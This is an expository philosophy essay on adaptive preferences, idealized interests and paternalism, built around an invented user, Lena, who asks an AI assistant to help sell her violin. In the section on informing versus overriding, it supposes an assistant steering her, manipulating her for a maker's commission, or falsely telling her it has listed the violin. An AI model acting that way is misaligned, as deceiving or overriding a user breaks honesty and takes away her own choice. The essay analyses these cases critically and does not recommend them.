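# Adaptive preferences, idealized interests and whether an AI can know a person's true good

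## Wishes, interests and who may judge a person's good

A person's good, or well-being, is whatever makes their life go well for them. The ordinary way to find out what is good for someone is to ask them, and this mostly works. But people sometimes form their wishes in bad circumstances. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach a bunch of grapes decides that they are sour. Philosophers call a wish like the fox's an adaptive preference, meaning one formed in response to restricted options. Ignorance and manipulation can also lead people to want things that are not good for them.

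One proposed remedy is idealization, which corrects people's actual desires by imagining what they would want if they were better informed, more rational or more reflective. Philosophers disagree about whether this identifies a person's good, and about what anyone who did identify it could do with the knowledge.

These questions used to concern mainly parents, doctors and governments. They now concern AI systems too, because so many people ask AI for advice. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% of whom had asked AI for advice. That figure covers advice of any kind, so the share who ask about their own lives may be much smaller. *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* (Reuters, 2026) reports on a survey of 3,800 people, which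 found that nearly one in two young people in Europe had discussed intimate or personal matters with a chatbot.

In an invented case, a woman named Lena was once a keen violinist. She now lives in a town with no orchestra and with a partner who mocks her playing, and she does not know that a nearby ensemble has a paid place. She tells an AI assistant that she never much cared for music, and asks it to help her sell her violin.

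### What Lena says, what she prefers and what is good for her

A stated wish is what a person says they want, whatever caused them to want it. Lena's stated wish is to sell the violin, and the assistant can read it directly in what she wrote.

Her preferences are harder to know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y". "Lena prefers the money to the violin" therefore describes Lena's own ranking, and it can be true even if the money would not be better for her. What she says may also differ from what she prefers, for example if she wrote the message with her partner looking over her shoulder.

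A considered preference is one that a person would keep after examining it critically. Philosophers have long disagreed about how far such criticism can go. David Hume held that reason alone can never oppose passion in directing the will, and his followers conclude that a preference is open to criticism only if it rests on other preferences and beliefs or is inconsistent with the person's other preferences. Others think criticism can go further. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* mentions second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences. An addict may prefer not to prefer smoking, which gives the addict a reason of their own to criticize the craving.

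The same entry discusses an example from the philosopher Richard Brandt that bears on Lena's case. A rich man has an aversion to luxury goods that he acquired growing up poor. Brandt thought the man could get over it by telling himself firmly, and maybe repeatedly, that his situation had changed. Critics reply that this depends on why the aversion persists. If the man avoids luxuries because he believes they will ruin him, correcting the belief will remove the aversion, but the mistake was in the belief. If the aversion has become a trait of his, he can know that he is rich and still dislike luxury, and it is not obvious that he is being irrational. Lena could be in either position. If she wants to sell because she thinks there is nowhere to play, a sentence about the ensemble might change her mind. If years without music have left her indifferent to it, she might hear about the ensemble,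 believe what she is told and sell anyway.

Her good is a third thing. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) defines well-being as what is intrinsically good for someone, as opposed to things like wealth that are valuable only as a means. The money for a violin is good for Lena only through what she does with it. "Good for" also differs from plain "good". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but isn't good for the painting. Likewise, even if more violin playing would make the world better, that would not show that playing is good for Lena.

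### Three theories of well-being

What a person's good consists in, and who is well placed to judge it, both depend on the theory of well-being. Most philosophers use the division into three theories that Derek Parfit set out in 1984.

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, Lena has the best access to how her days feel, but whether she should sell depends on how the coming years would feel with and without the violin, and someone else might predict that better. John Stuart Mill, who ranked some pleasures above others by their quality, left the ranking to "competent judges" who had experienced both kinds. Something like his test would favour Lena's judgment, since she has lived with music and without it.

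Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled. The view owes much of its popularity to economists, who found pleasure hard to measure and turned to preferences, which people's choices could reveal. People usually know what they want, so this theory seems to give the most weight to Lena's own word, but they don't always know whether they have got it. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that gives its user any experience they like. A woman on the machine believes that she is writing a great novel when she isn't, so her desire to write one goes unfulfilled without her noticing. Few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a person better off. Many move to an informed-desire theory, on which a person's good is determined by what they would want under idealization. Some of them picture an ideal adviser, a fully informed version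 of Lena who says what the actual Lena should want. Because such theories make a person's good depend on what they would want with better information, a well-informed outsider could in principle see Lena's good more clearly than she does.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them, and commonly list friendship and knowledge among the goods. On this view Lena has no special standing to judge her own good, and critics call the theory élitist for that reason. Its defenders can restore some of that standing in two ways. They can say that the items on the list benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them, which makes Lena's own reactions part of the evidence. Or they can put autonomy on the list, so that making a decision for her deprives her of some of the good the decision was meant to secure.

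Samuel Clark, in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being*, thinks that Parfit's division obscures as much as it clarifies, partly because the word "objective" combines several ideas. It can mean that well-being is not up to the person, that it is not a mental state, that other people can know it, or that other people may interfere with it, and none of these follows automatically from the others. Clark proposes a scale for who can know a person's well-being. At one end it is like pain, about which the sufferer cannot be mistaken, and at the other it is like a spot of paint on one's own forehead, which only others can see. He rejects the first extreme because a small child who wants to explore the electrical sockets is plainly wrong about what is good for her. Most of the argument about AI concerns positions between the two extremes.

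### Ignorance, adaptation and manipulation

The simplest reason a wish can be a poor guide to a person's good is ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being describes an orphan who began training as a monk at the earliest age and has led a very sheltered life. He can stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of either job. His wish is sincere and nobody has deceived him, but it is very little evidence of whether he would do better outside. Lena's ignorance is milder, because she knows what playing in company is like and lacks only one fact.

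In adaptation, a person's wants shrink to fit what they can have. Lena's town has no orchestra, and wanting to play when there is nobody to play with is unpleasant, so it would be easier not to want it. Her remark that she "never much cared" for music fits this pattern, because it is false about her past, but it is weak evidence because people's tastes also simply change. A taste that Lena has outgrown can look the same from outside as one she has given up because she could not pursue it, and the two may not feel very different to her either. Formal accounts of adaptive preference are largely attempts to distinguish them.

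In manipulation, someone else shapes a person's wish by getting around their judgment. Post-hypnotic suggestion is a textbook example, but most real cases are less clear. If Lena's partner mocks her playing to make her stop, he is manipulating her, or close to it. If he is merely unkind, his mockery is part of the surroundings she has adapted to. An AI assistant could also be a manipulator, for instance if its maker took a commission on second-hand violins.

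It matters which of these is at work, because they need different remedies. A fact can correct ignorance, at least of Lena's sort. Someone who is being manipulated needs to get away from the manipulator, and more facts may do little good while the mockery continues. An adapted wish may change only after the person's options have really changed and some time has passed, and it may not change even then. Lena's wish could have all three sources at once, and nothing in her message lets the assistant tell them apart.

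### Knowing what is good for someone and deciding it

If the assistant does work out that keeping the violin would be better for Lena, it would have some epistemic authority, meaning standing that gives others reason to accept its judgment in place of their own. This differs from practical authority, which is standing to decide what is done.

Clark uses two everyday examples to show that expertise about a person's good and the right to decide don't imply each other (he writes of "political" authority, since his concern is the state). One person ought not to steal another's cigarettes, but that doesn't show that cigarettes are healthy. And Clark has the authority to manage his own pension, although a financial adviser knows far more about pension funds. He argues that getting from "this would be best for her" to "we may do it to her" requires a theory of what it is right to do, an account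 of whatever else is at stake, such as her autonomy, and some reason to expect that interfering would work. Even a perfect judge of her own good can be weak-willed, so interference may still help her. Clark notes that a public smoking ban helps people who already want to give up.

The political philosopher David Estlund calls skipping these steps the "expert/boss fallacy." *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) answers the suggestion that economists should get extra votes because they know best about policy. Even if they do, Estlund replies, other reasonable citizens could doubt it, and he asks, "what makes you boss?" Consent could give an expert authority in some settings, but Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people never consented to the government that rules them. Lena did turn to the assistant of her own accord, but she asked for help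 with a sale, and it would be a stretch to read that as consent to a ruling on what music means to her.

Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, argues that expertise can ground legitimate political authority. She limits the claim because political decisions often involve complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. Her position is compatible with Estlund's narrower point that authority does not simply follow from expertise. But it means that the quality of the knowledge matters, and that a sufficiently reliable expert may have an answer to "who made you boss?"

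### From informing to overriding

The assistant has many options between doing exactly what Lena asks and refusing to let her do it. The mildest is to inform her, by mentioning the ensemble and the paid place and leaving the rest to her. It can also advise her by adding a recommendation, such as waiting a month before selling. Both let her judge for herself, provided the assistant is open about what it is doing.

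Steering, by contrast, means arranging matters so that one choice becomes more likely. The assistant might put the ensemble's advertisement at the top of every reply, or make the sale sound more tedious than it is. Lena still makes the final choice, but the assistant has bypassed her judgment. Overriding means acting against her stated wish, for example by telling her that it has listed the violin when it hasn't. If the motive is her own good, steering and overriding are both forms of paternalism, which means interfering with or bypassing a person's judgment for the sake of their good. The boundaries are not sharp, because an assistant can also steer Lena with true information, for example by telling her about the paid place but leaving out that forty people have applied for it.

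Philosophers also classify paternalism by how voluntary the person's choice is. *Liberalism and Public Health Ethics* sets out the usual liberal rule for governments, which permits soft paternalism but not hard paternalism. Soft paternalism stops people from harming themselves when their choices are substantially non-voluntary because of coercion, subtle manipulation, a serious lack of information or emotions that distort their reasoning. Hard paternalism interferes with choices that are voluntary enough. Since every choice is non-voluntary to some degree, the rule depends on a threshold. Lena's ignorance of the ensemble might put her below it, but the assistant can tell her about the ensemble in one sentence, and then it can no longer cite her ignorance as a reason to interfere. It is much harder to settle whether adaptation by itself makes a choice less than voluntary.

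### Where the positions part

Three disagreements run through the literature, and a view on one of them does not commit anyone to a view on the others.

Advisers might disagree about whether adapted wishes count. If Lena is indifferent to music because of her town and her partner, one adviser might disregard her indifference as a symptom of those circumstances. Another might still treat it as her wish, since circumstances shape everyone's wishes and this is the life she has to live.

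Philosophers disagree about whether idealizing a person's desires reveals her good. If Lena knew about the ensemble and remembered accurately what playing had meant to her, she might want to keep the violin. Supporters of informed-desire theories think this shows what is good for the Lena who is selling it. Critics suspect that the better-informed Lena is in effect a different person with her own wants.

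Even the theory that gives Lena's opinion the least weight doesn't settle whether knowing a person's good justifies overriding them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on well-being observes, a highly élitist conception of the good is logically compatible with a strict ban on paternalism, and on some readings Mill held roughly that combination. Someone could be certain that Lena is making a mistake and still think she has the right to sell the violin.

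## The case against taking adapted wishes at face value

Circumstances shape everyone's wishes, so the fact that Lena's town and her partner shaped hers is not by itself a reason to discount them. Anyone who wants to set some wishes aside because of their origins has to say which origins are bad, and why. Philosophers have given several answers, each with its own definition of an adaptive preference, so they don't always agree about which wishes are adaptive.

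### Elster's fox and Colburn's repair

The term "adaptive preferences" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster, who was raising a problem for utilitarianism, understood here as the view that society should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued in 2016), Elster considers what a utilitarian would say about keeping the fox away from the grapes. It seems the utilitarian would say that the fox loses nothing, since he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was already sure he would never eat them, which makes it hard to justify keeping him away by appealing to what he wants.

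The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing the change. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people see the limits on their options and deliberately change their desires to fit. A student who has no chance of becoming a surgeon and sets out to develop an interest in nursing is planning her character, and Elster thinks she can do so without losing autonomy. He adds that adaptation tends to make people give up more than they have to. It also usually makes the unavailable option look worse, whereas character planning makes the available ones look better.

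Elster is less clear about why the fox's way of changing is worse than the student's. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that Elster treats autonomy as "a mere residual", meaning what remains after we remove the desires that formed in suspect ways. That is circular, because we need some idea of autonomy to know which ways are suspect. Colburn then considers and rejects three readings of Elster's contrast. Adaptation can't be bad just because it is a causal process, since character planning is one too. It also can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since people hardly ever cultivate a desire for food or sleep on purpose, and eating and sleeping don't threaten autonomy.

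On the third reading, character planning occurs when people's higher-order preferences (their preferences about what to prefer) shape their ordinary ones, while adaptation occurs when mere drives shape them. Colburn objects with a case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has been brought up to want to obey her husband. She would rather not wash the dishes, but wishes she didn't have such disobedient preferences. On this reading, she is planning her character when she suppresses her reluctance, yet the reluctance seems to be the part of her that is most her own.

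Colburn bases his repair on autonomy, which he defines as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision. He argues that covert influence undermines autonomy. An influence on someone's preference is covert if it can explain the preference only while it stays hidden from that person. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. If the manager tells them what he did, they may still want it, but they will either have found their own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the hidden frames no longer explain a sincere preference. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour if he knows that he calls them sour only because they are out of reach. The student who took up nursing knew what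 she was doing all along, so nothing covert explains her preference.

This is a good account of the fox. Colburn (2015) extends it to well-being in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, and proposes that satisfying a preference improves a life only if the preference has no covert explanation. Bruckner (2011) had already objected, in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, that Colburn had not shown anything to be wrong with covertly formed preferences. A second difficulty arises when the influence is open. Suppose a woman says that her parents raised her to put her husband first, that this is why she wants to, and that she is glad of it. She isn't hiding anything from herself, so her wish may well pass Colburn's test, and anyone who still finds it troubling needs a different explanation.

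### Sen and Nussbaum on contented deprivation

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum came to the subject through the more practical problem of how to tell whether people are badly off. In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum criticizes what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally and that society should base its choices on some aggregate of them. Her objection draws on the lives of women in India.

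Vasanti stayed for years in an abusive marriage. She hated the abuse but seems to have thought of it as part of a woman's lot. She eventually left, and now helps other battered women report their cases to the police. Jayamma worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children and also did all the housework. She didn't protest about any of this or think it was wrong. Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy.

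If a government simply adds up preferences as it finds them, it will count Jayamma's silence in favour of her wages and conclude that the villagers don't need a well. Nussbaum thinks this is absurd, and Sen's favourite evidence suggests that such cases are not rare. It comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out near Calcutta in 1944, shortly after the Great Bengal Famine. Widows in India tended to be especially deprived of food and health care, yet Nussbaum reports that only 2.5% of them in the survey ranked their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 45.6% of widowers. No widow chose "indifferent", which Sen regards as the more subjective of the two categories.

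The survey does not show exactly how much the widows had adapted. Nussbaum bases the claim that they were worse off on what is generally true of widows, not on medical examinations of the women surveyed. She also notes that adaptation can have the opposite effect, since men used to a wife's care may have felt unusually discontented without it. Some of the gap could therefore be due to widowers complaining more, though this would also make self-reports a poor measure of health.

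Sen has a second argument that doesn't depend on adaptation. He thinks it matters in itself if a person can't get the nourishment she needs, not only because she is dissatisfied about it. Something would still be wrong even if people could be trained to be perfectly happy on too little food. The legal theorist Cass Sunstein, whom Nussbaum also discusses, argues that laws help to produce people's preferences (people tend to value an item more once they own it, for example), so it would be circular to justify the laws by appealing to those preferences.

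Nussbaum thinks Elster's definition of adaptive preferences is too broad, because most people who once wanted to be opera singers or basketball stars drop the ambition when they find out they can't, and are probably better off for it. In her view it is also too narrow, because it only covers people who, like Elster's fox with the grapes, wanted something before giving it up. Many women never wanted education or equal pay because nobody led them to think such things were for them. Nussbaum thinks Jayamma's acceptance is bad because she has adapted to the absence of something people have a right to. Identifying such cases requires an account of what people have a right to, which Nussbaum supplies with her list of central capabilities, the things a person must be able to do and be to live a decent human life.

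Nussbaum still gives weight to what people want. The women in Andhra Pradesh are pleased with the changes and would not choose to go back, and she treats this as evidence that the programme was good for them. A sceptic could say that they have only adapted again, this time to the programme. Elster's work offers a partial reply, because he thought that adaptive preferences reverse easily when circumstances change, whereas changes that come from learning tend to last. But Nussbaum concedes that the way preferences change can't settle whether the change is an improvement. A women's organisation in Ahmedabad shows its members videos of poor women doing new kinds of work, which gives them the confidence to try it. Other videos could just as effectively teach women to stay indoors. She says we call the first kind an improvement because we already think that self-respect and economic agency are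 good. Her case therefore depends on how well she can defend her list of what is good.

### Khader on lost flourishing

Serene Khader, a philosopher who works on development ethics, agrees that the problem with these preferences is the harm they do to people. Later writers often use an example found in her *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), in which women in South Asia undernourish themselves so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. On Khader's definition, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and if she would probably give it up in better conditions. The definition does not require that she lack autonomy.

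Khader leaves autonomy out of her account partly because development workers who decide that a woman's wishes are not really her own can easily start to discount whatever else she tells them. If they say instead that she isn't getting enough to eat, they identify a problem without casting doubt on her judgment. Khader also wants a conception of flourishing broad enough that different cultures can fill in the details differently.

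Khader warns that outsiders may mistake an unfamiliar idea of a good life for a damaged one, or see a distorted preference where a person is making the best of a bad situation. A woman who eats last may be keeping the goodwill of in-laws on whom she will depend if her husband dies, and she may know exactly how eating last harms her. Lecturing her on nutrition would then be useless, because she needs another source of security. Khader proposes starting from the assumption that people generally want to flourish, and looking for the barriers that make an odd-looking choice sensible before concluding that something is wrong with the person's desires.

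### Enoch's injustice criterion

Consent changes what other people may do, so when someone consents, it is harder to avoid asking whether they did so autonomously. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, begins from the thought that consent is both important and suspicious, since oppressed people sometimes consent to their own oppression. John Stuart Mill ruled out state coercion against Mormon polygamy on the ground that the women entered it voluntarily. Enoch criticizes him for not asking what had shaped their will.

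He first sets aside cases that only look like adaptation. A teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she isn't talented enough for music and chooses philosophy. If she merely prefers philosophy to law, her ranking hasn't changed and her choice isn't suspicious. Her preference is adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy to music, so that she would now choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. If her ranking changes because she learns that a composer's life would demand more of her than she had thought, that isn't adaptation either, because she has found out something about the option itself. The woman in Mill's example may also not have adapted her preferences. She may want to become a man's third wife only because her community offers her nothing better, in which case she has chosen the best of some bad options.

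Enoch then argues that the preferences that remain are often irrational in one way. A man who is offered money to believe that the number of stars is even has a reason to get himself to believe it, but no evidence that it is true. The teenager who comes to prefer philosophy because it hurts to go on wanting music is in much the same position. Her reason concerns the effects of having the preference, not the merits of philosophy. Many philosophers call this a reason of the wrong kind. But Enoch does not think it follows that she should have resisted the change, since adapting can make a life much better and under oppression may be a means of survival. More importantly, he thinks a preference held for bad reasons can still be fully a person's own.

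So Enoch looks for the defect elsewhere. On the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential view, a desire is autonomous if it fits with the person's higher-order desires. Enoch replies that a woman who starves herself for her husband may approve of doing so at every level, and that this makes her predicament worse. On another view, a wish for one's own malnutrition is nonautonomous because of its content, whatever its source. Enoch answers that a woman might make the same sacrifice out of love in a society that put no pressure on her to do it. Conversely, someone could use unjust means to give a person good preferences, and those would not be fully autonomous either. That leaves the history of the preference, but outside causes help to produce every preference, so Enoch needs to say which causes undermine autonomy. He doubts that anyone can do this in morally neutral terms.

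He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person helped to shape it in the relevant way. The fox's preference passes this test because nobody wronged him. If the grapes had been his by right and someone had wrongly put them out of reach, his change of heart would not have been fully autonomous.

The phrase "in the right way" is needed because of cases like this one. A kidnapper holds a man for years in a room with a piano. The man comes to love playing and keeps it up after his release. Without the kidnapping he might never have touched a piano, but its injustice seems to have had nothing to do with his love of playing. Enoch admits that he has no exact rule for identifying such cases. He also treats autonomy as a matter of degree, so that a preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference.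 A preference may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it without the injustice. A person can also make a preference her own later, perhaps by understanding how she came to have it and endorsing it anyway.

One of Enoch's examples closely resembles Lena's case. Suppose the teenager, who now prefers philosophy, lets a friend take her musical instruments. If she adapted because she lacked talent, her consent is valid and the friend has not stolen anything. But if she adapted because someone deprived her of musical opportunities or lied about her prospects, her consent may not be fully valid, even if the friend had no part in the wrong.

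Enoch draws a similar conclusion about interference, and he calls that conclusion dangerous. We normally have a reason not to interfere with people's choices, because people should direct their own lives. That reason weakens to the extent that injustice shaped the preference behind a choice, and it may disappear. Enoch offers a milder version for readers who resist this. People have some reason to help a friend with a plan that isn't very wise, because it is the friend's plan. They have less reason to help if the friend has the plan only because others treated him unjustly.

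Even on this view, an adaptive preference is never in itself a reason to interfere. Interventions are expensive and often fail, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether injustice shaped a preference. A woman who picks the best of some bad options is still fully protected from interference, though her choice does not excuse whoever limited her to those options. And if a choice doesn't reflect a person's own deep commitments, she may still have a claim to make the final decision, which Enoch treats as a separate value.

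### Pettigrew on how the preference formed

Pettigrew (2024) argues in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* that injustice can shape a preference without making it less autonomous. He describes a gay man in a violently homophobic society who has always preferred to solve his problems alone. The man can't end the attacks and police intimidation alone, so he grudgingly joins an activist group, and over time the shared work becomes part of what gives his life meaning. He would now rather fight alongside others even if he could win alone. This preference is adaptive in Enoch's strict sense, and oppression helped to produce it, but Pettigrew is reluctant to call it nonautonomous. Enoch could reply that, as with the piano, the injustice didn't shape the preference "in the right way". But the man's preference is a direct response to his oppression,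 so the reply depends heavily on that phrase, which Enoch leaves vague.

Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's view is circular. Suppose a society offers women caring roles and men self-interested ones, and its members grow up with moderate preferences that suit the roles they will get. Everyone gets what they want, and nobody wants anything unreasonable. Whether the society is oppressive seems to depend partly on whether its members' preferences are adaptive in the bad way. But on Enoch's view, whether they are depends on whether the society is oppressive. The objection is strongest against people who judge a society by how well it satisfies preferences. Someone with an independent account of justice, like Nussbaum's, could object to the division of roles directly.

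Pettigrew proposes a refinement in *Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. He keeps the focus on unjust social pressure but argues that what matters is how the pressure produced the preference. In one of his cases, a guest admires an ornament and the host offers it as a gift. The host sincerely wants others to have what they want, but only because his family punished him whenever he sought something for himself, and having selfless preferences was safer than faking them. Pettigrew thinks it would be somewhat wrong to take the ornament. In another case, a patient agrees to a risky operation because everyone around her, from teachers to novelists, has taught her that a life without work is worthless. He thinks her consent is also less than fully effective.

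Pettigrew compares the host and the patient with Holt, who never wanted children. Society penalizes childless people and Holt's partner adds to the pressure, so Holt gives in and has a child, still not wanting one. But looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenting. Imaginative play, which once seemed dull, comes to seem like a way to bond. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew thinks the consent is fully effective, although the preference behind it would never have existed without unjust pressure. Holt formed that preference by paying attention to what looking after a child is like. The host's fear of punishment left him little room to make up his own mind, while the patient had room but no access to other ways of thinking.

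This seems right about the host and the patient, but Holt is a harder case. Pettigrew's claim covers only the second child, since Holt agreed to the first to avoid penalties. Parents who can't undo their decision also have a strong motive to see it in a good light. Pettigrew himself mentions that people sometimes rationalize a choice afterwards and so come to prefer it. Someone who has done that may describe the change just as Holt would, by citing things they have learned to notice.

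### What each test needs to know about Lena

Lena's remark that she "never much cared" for music has two features typical of what Elster calls sour grapes. She has given up more than her situation required, since she could have stopped hoping to play in an orchestra and still remembered that she loved music. She has also made the option that seemed unavailable look worse. But to be confident, Elster would need to know whether her interest began to fade before or after she moved to a town with no orchestra, since only fading after the move would support adaptation. He would also need to know whether she gave up her interest on purpose. He wouldn't need to know whether she could in fact have played somewhere, because people adapt to the options they think they have, and Lena didn't know about the ensemble that was there all along.

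Colburn's test is whether her indifference could survive her knowing its cause. In principle, someone could find out by suggesting to her that she stopped caring because she had nowhere to play. If she agrees and finds that she now wants to keep the violin, the old explanation was probably covert. If she agrees and still wants to sell it, she may have reasons of her own, but she may also have acquired them during the conversation. This test is easier to carry out than Elster's, but it can change the attitude it is meant to measure.

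Nussbaum and Khader would be less interested in the violin. Nussbaum's political aim is for people to be able to do certain central things, whether or not they choose to, so she would not worry about a Lena who could easily play but doesn't care to. A Lena who has come to think that her partner is entitled to show her contempt looks much more like Jayamma. Khader would want to know what Lena loses by selling the violin and what she gets for it. If the money is for a deposit on a flat of her own, selling could be a very sensible choice, and an adviser who saw only a damaged musician would be making the mistake Khader warns about.

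Enoch would first ask what alternative Lena is comparing selling with. If she would still love to play with others, and is selling because the violin would otherwise sit in a cupboard, her preference isn't adaptive. If she really has lost interest in music, Enoch would separate the town's influence from her partner's. The lack of an orchestra wrongs nobody, but her partner's persistent mockery may well wrong her, depending on how cruel it was and what it was for. Enoch therefore needs to know whether she would have lost interest in the same town with a kinder partner. If so, her wish to sell may be fully autonomous. If she would have gone on playing alone in the evenings, it probably isn't, and anyone helping her sell has less reason to do so than if it were.

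Pettigrew would also need to know why Lena stopped wanting to play. She might have stopped because wanting it exposed her to ridicule, in which case she is like the host with the ornament. Or the mockery might have driven her to spend her evenings at a choir or a pottery class, which she came to love for its own sake. She could then consent to the sale as fully as Holt consents to a second child, even though her partner treated her equally badly in both versions.

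Lena is probably the best source for most of these facts, but she has already misremembered how she felt about music. Her partner, the other obvious witness, has a stake in the answer. Enoch acknowledges that his own test faces this difficulty, and adds that finding out the facts may require inquiries that would be wrong to make.

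## The case that adapted wishes still count

Those tests all assume that at least some adapted wishes are flawed, and that the hard part is telling which. Several philosophers think this suspicion goes too far. Some doubt that the people in the standard examples have changed what they want. Others accept the change but argue that the new wants give reasons as good as any.

### Bargains that look like changed wishes

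Enoch sets aside people who choose the best of several bad options, because their preferences haven't adapted. In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) thinks that most of the people discussed in the literature belong in this group. She separates desire, which she thinks critics picture as a felt yearning, from preference, which is a disposition to choose one thing over another given all the relevant information. People can still prefer something after they have stopped yearning for it. Baber, for example, is on a diet and no longer craves cheese, but she would eat it if it didn't make her gain weight.

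She reads Nussbaum's examples in the same way. Jayamma, the brick-kiln worker, would most like a better job. Failing that, she would rather do her present job calmly than with outrage. She has seen how things go for women like her and reasonably concludes that she won't get the better job, so she settles for staying calm. Vasanti preferred a home without beatings, but she preferred a home with occasional beatings to living on the street, which she thought was the alternative. Her own family then took her back, contrary to custom, and she chose to live with them.

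If Baber is right, Jayamma is badly off by her own ranking, so a preference utilitarian has no reason to treat her silence as support for her wages. She needs better options, and her preferences don't need to be fixed.

Baber accepts that preferences sometimes adapt, and cites the 1973 bank robbery in Stockholm as an example. Several hostages became attached to their captors, and one begged the prime minister to let her leave with them. The hostages did not eagerly take the chance to escape, so their preferences seem to have really changed. The women of Andhra Pradesh, by contrast, started demanding clean water once they learned they might get it.

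This contrast is weaker evidence than Baber suggests. A woman who takes up a new option may have preferred it all along, or its arrival may have reversed an earlier adaptation, as Elster would predict. Baber replies that the women are unlikely to have said beforehand that they disliked clean water. This reply is convincing about water, but less so about social norms. The share of Nigerian women who said that a husband could be justified in beating his wife fell from 44% in 2003 to 21% in 2013. Baber suggests that many women in such surveys were only reporting the local rules, and that education showed them that other rules existed. But a real change in values would produce the same figures.

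Baber defines preference so broadly that a student who has never heard of Sanskrit can prefer studying it to studying Spanish, because the student would choose it if she knew about it. Baber's defence of people's actual preferences therefore depends on claims about what they would choose with better information, and those claims are often hard to check.

### Fitting desire to circumstance

People in Baber's examples have kept their old preferences, but Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends some people who have lost theirs. He thinks critics fail to distinguish several kinds of psychological change. People may still want something but come to think it immoral. They may resign themselves, having learned from repeated failure or constant belittling that what they want doesn't matter. They may decide, like the fox, that the thing is no good, or fall into a habit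 of dwelling on its defects. Or they may stop wanting it because they can't get it and wanting it makes them unhappy, as when someone gets over a former lover. Breakey calls this last change Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and thinks it is often wise.

Breakey's main reason is happiness. A desire that can't be fulfilled causes anxiety and then disappointment. The wanting can itself be unpleasant, and it competes with desires the person could satisfy. Breakey also thinks that giving up such desires can make people freer. He quotes the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who said that whoever can grant or withhold what a person wants is that person's master. This is true within limits, but a bully may be quite content with a victim who has stopped wanting whatever he would have refused her.

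Breakey agrees with Baber that Vasanti never came to prefer the beatings. But where Baber thinks she made a sensible bargain based on a mistaken forecast, which better information could correct, Breakey thinks she was resigned, having learned that her own suffering gives nobody a reason to act. If Breakey is right, telling her about a place to stay may not be enough, because she also has to believe she is entitled to go there.

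Breakey limits his defence in two ways. Adaptation goes wrong when it rests on a mistake about what is available, and a preference that is reasonable for one person in her circumstances is a poor guide to what others should have. A woman may sensibly stop wanting a career in a society that won't allow her one, but she makes the fox's mistake if she concludes that careers are wrong for her daughters. Breakey would therefore respect her adapted preferences when she gives or withholds consent for herself, but not use them to decide what opportunities other people get.

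Donald Bruckner offers a more general test. He holds that an adapted preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. It then gives her a reason to act, as an ordinary preference does, though other reasons can outweigh it. Bruckner asks whether she could autonomously keep the preference, however she acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing because of how she came to love tennis would only harm her again.

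It is hard to say how much reflection this test should require. Bruckner admits that people can endorse irrational things on reflection, and that requiring full information about the alternatives would be too demanding. Enoch's example of the woman who starves herself for her husband and approves of doing so is also a problem, since she may well pass the test. Bruckner could say that her preference gives her some reason to continue, but that her health gives her a much stronger reason to stop. But then the objection to her preference is about her health and no longer about how she acquired the preference.

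### Whether adaptation is the problem

Dale Dorsey calls adaptation a red herring in all such cases. He takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive.

Two invented cases show why this is plausible. One woman eats too little because she grew up with scarcity and has stopped wanting more. Another grew up with plenty and eats just as little because of an odd taste. If undernourishment is bad for the first woman, it is also bad for the second, whose preference isn't adaptive. And the teenager who gave up composing for philosophy may have adapted without any harm. The critics' own theories partly support Dorsey. Nussbaum objects to the loss of things people have a right to, Khader to the loss of flourishing and Enoch to injustice, but none of them objects to adaptation as such. Adaptation could still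 be a useful warning sign, since people who have adapted to very little have often been treated badly.

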